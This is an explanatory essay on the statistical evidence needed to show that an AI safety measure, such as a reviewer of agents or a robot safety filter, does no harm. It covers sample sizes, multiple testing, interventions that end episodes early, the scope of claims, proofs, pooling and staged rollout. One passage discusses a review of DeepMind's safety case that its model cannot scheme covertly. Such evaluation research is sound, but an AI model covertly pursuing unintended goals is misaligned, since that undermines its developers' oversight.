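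These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Yang and colleagues point out that robot trials in one session share lighting, calibration and an operator. If trials within a session have a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials in 15 sessions of 20 give as much information as about 103 independent trials. Rerunning an AI agent on the same tasks causes a similar problem.

Matching runs can reduce the number needed. If only 0.5% of matched pairs end differently with and without the measure, roughly 1,200 pairs are enough for one condition, compared with 4,900 runs per arm without matching.

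Published tests are often far smaller than this. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports a non-inferiority test of language-model agents on 15 tasks in six variants, with a margin of 0.10 in reward. Four of the six variants failed only because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants with the same configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133, so chance alone could produce a change larger than the margin.

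Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with models that recognise handwritten digits. They allowed a loss of three percentage points on any digit and had 35 to 37 test images of each. Every proposed update failed the test, including some that were more accurate on average than the old model. The test needs a lot of data because it makes few assumptions. By their formula, an update that scored the same as the old model on the test images would need about 6,700 images of each digit to pass.

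### Two hundred tests at once

Suppose an evaluator looks for harm instead, and tests each of 200 conditions at the 5% level. If the measure has no effect anywhere, about ten tests will still indicate harm by chance, and at least one almost certainly will. An opponent of the measure could publish only the tests that indicate harm.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test uses a significance level of 0.025%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%. But a test that would have detected a real harm 80% of the time now detects it only about 16% of the time. Retesting the flagged conditions on new data is often better, because it reduces the expected number of false alarms from ten to about 0.5 and still catches 64% of such harms.

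A claim that the measure passes everywhere does not need this correction. If the measure does unacceptable harm at one condition, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test there. The evaluator clears it only if it passes every test, so requiring 199 other passes can't make a wrong clearance more likely.

Correcting for false alarms makes the weaker check, which requires only that the test detect no harm, more likely to pass a harmful update. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an update did slightly more harm than the margin allowed to one group of test cases and improved all the others. With a single group, the update passed the weaker check in 93% of trials. With 32 groups and the correction, it passed in 99.7%. It passed a non-inferiority test of every group in only 2.6%.

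Testing many versions of a measure requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who had 100 harmful versions and released any that passed an ordinary 5% test. The developer released a harmful version in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of versions reduced this to 3.0%. The developer can also choose a version using one set of data and test only that version on another.

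### Episodes that end early

More data does not help with outcomes that nobody could have observed. If a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, or a reviewer stops an agent, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If k of n episodes ended badly and another m ended early with the outcome unresolved, the true share of bad outcomes in the sample lies between

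k/n and (k + m)/n

With 5 bad outcomes and 40 unresolved ones in 1,000 episodes, the share of bad outcomes is between 0.5%, if none of the unresolved ones are bad, and 4.5%, if all of them are. This range reflects the unresolved outcomes and is not a confidence interval, so a hundred times as many episodes with the same proportions would give the same range. The evaluator still has to allow for sampling error on top of it.

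The range can be too wide to determine the sign of B. Suppose those 1,000 episodes are the baseline, where people had to step in to prevent accidents. With the safety measure, every episode ran to its end and 2% ended badly. The measure may then have reduced bad outcomes by up to 2.5 percentage points or increased them by up to 1.5.

The rate is about 0.5% if the 40 unresolved episodes would have gone like the rest. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on why they ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes episodes that reach a step limit fixed in advance from those that end because of something the agent did. An evaluator can plausibly use statistical methods for incomplete data on episodes that hit the limit, because the stop adds no information about how they would have ended. People usually step in because an episode looks dangerous,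 so the episodes they stop would probably have gone worse than average. But assuming that every stop prevented an accident gives the safety driver or reviewer credit for false alarms.

In a simulated environment, an evaluator can sometimes find out what a blocked action would have done. BLINDSPOT, by Asif and colleagues, includes a template for returning to a recorded point in an agent's run and trying a different action. They use it to find out which interventions would have prevented harm, but an evaluator could also use it to let a blocked action go ahead in a sandbox. If this showed that 20 of the 40 unresolved episodes would have ended badly and 10 safely, the baseline range would narrow to between 2.5% and 3.5%, and the measure's 2% would be an improvement in this sample.

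Some replays will still have no clear result, and the template includes "indeterminate" as a possible outcome. An agent may also act differently on a second replay, and a sandbox can't show how real people would have reacted.

### Claims wider than the tests

Even a well-run test supports claims only about the conditions it represents. If a company tests the reviewer on coding agents for a month and then says the reviewer does no harm, readers may assume the claim also covers other agents, other users and later versions.

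*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how easily a claim's scope can go unstated. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This claim is about ability and does not compare a measure with its absence, but a no-harm claim needs the same details about scope. The reviewers found the main claim very broad, and they had to define "severe harm" themselves because DeepMind had not. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted the case to explain what observations would invalidate it, since developers are actively improving some of the abilities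 it assumes the model lacks.

Duffey makes every result conditional. An evaluator using his method must state which scenarios the simulator generates, how people and tools enter the simulation, which values count and what the limits are. If the simulator matches reality poorly, he wants readers to treat the results as "bounds under stated assumptions".

His own worked example shows why the conditions matter. He simulates an aggressive policy over 20 steps, with a 2% chance at each step that conditions turn bad and stay bad. The policy leads to an unacceptable total loss in 7.8% of runs. If the chance at each step were 1%, about 3.9% of runs would end that way. An evaluator with a limit of 5% would reject the policy under the first assumption and accept it under the second, and a report that gave only the verdict would leave out the assumption that decided it.

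A claim that states the conditions tested can be accurate without being useful. If a company has tested the reviewer only on coding agents, a customer who runs a medical agent learns little from the result.

### Proofs

A defender of the strict criterion can reply that a proof can cover points nobody has tested, as the proof for the reviewer's formula does. Yang and colleagues describe a filter for robots that takes a similar approach. Engineers define a set of safe states and a mathematical model of how the robot moves. At each step, the filter replaces the action the AI model proposes with the closest one that keeps the robot within the safe set, so the engineers don't have to predict what the AI model will propose.

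A proof's assumptions about the robot do have to be correct. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot arm must be able to stop before it reaches a person. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it has to keep 1.90 metres away. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres, so a proof based on 0.2 seconds would no longer apply if the company installed a slower AI model. Checking the reaction time takes far fewer test runs than observing rare collisions.

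A proof that the robot stays within the safe set also does not prove that B is never negative, because the filter might stop the robot from delivering something urgent. Finding the true worst case can take too much computation. Alamo and colleagues note that engineers can often solve a simplified problem instead, but the result may be too cautious. A harmless measure could then fail the test because the simplified problem includes cases that can't occur.

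### Pooling conditions

An evaluator can also combine similar conditions. Testing 20 groups instead of 200 separate conditions cuts the two million runs to about 200,000. Grouping assumes that the measure has much the same effect throughout each group. Suppose the measure raises the harm rate by three percentage points in one of a group's ten conditions and has no effect in the other nine. The average increase is 0.3 points, within the 0.5-point margin, even though the increase in that one condition is six times the margin.

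Pooling also changes the result in *Stateful CARS*. Most of the six variants failed when tested separately, but the interval for all six together ran from −0.089 to +0.100, which is just inside the 0.10 margin on the side of harm. Even so, the paper concludes that 15 tasks are too few to certify anything.

Yang and colleagues require enough evidence for each safety-critical combination of conditions separately, so good results in ordinary conditions cannot make up for missing evidence in dangerous ones. In their example of a hospital robot, 100,000 daytime runs in empty corridors provide no evidence of how the robot would handle a wet floor at night in a crowded corridor with a wheelchair user. An evaluator can sensibly pool the conditions where a mistake would do little harm and use the saved runs to test the others.

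### Staged deployment

The third way to reduce the burden is to release the measure to a few users, watch what happens and expand only if the results are good. The evaluator then learns from real conditions and doesn't have to guess the region in advance. But any harm that the evaluator finds this way has already affected users.

Small pilots provide little information about rare harm. If there are no incidents in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n. After 300 independent runs without an incident, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million runs. If the 300 runs are correlated and provide only as much information as 103 independent ones, the limit is about 3%.

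Staged deployment also assumes that early users resemble later ones. Volunteers may be more careful than average, and reviewers who handle a pilot's small volume of requests may tire when the volume grows. Yang and colleagues therefore say that companies should reassess evidence from a pilot when they move to full operation, and treat the system as new after any change to a part that affects safety. To estimate B, the company has to keep some comparable deployments without the measure at every stage. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of the measure from changes in users and tasks.

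Small losses in safety can add up over repeated releases to more than any single test would allow. If ten successive versions each raise the harm rate by 0.4 percentage points, each can pass a test that allows an increase of 0.5 points over the previous version, but the last version's harm rate is four points higher than the original's. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every version with a fixed reference or limiting the total loss.

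Finally, the company must be able to see the harm soon enough to stop it, and the harm must be reversible. An automatic shutdown that fails once in 10,000 uses by cutting power to medical equipment does not meet these conditions. There is about a 90% chance that the failure would not occur in a pilot of 1,000 uses, and if it did occur, the company would learn of it only after patients had been hurt.
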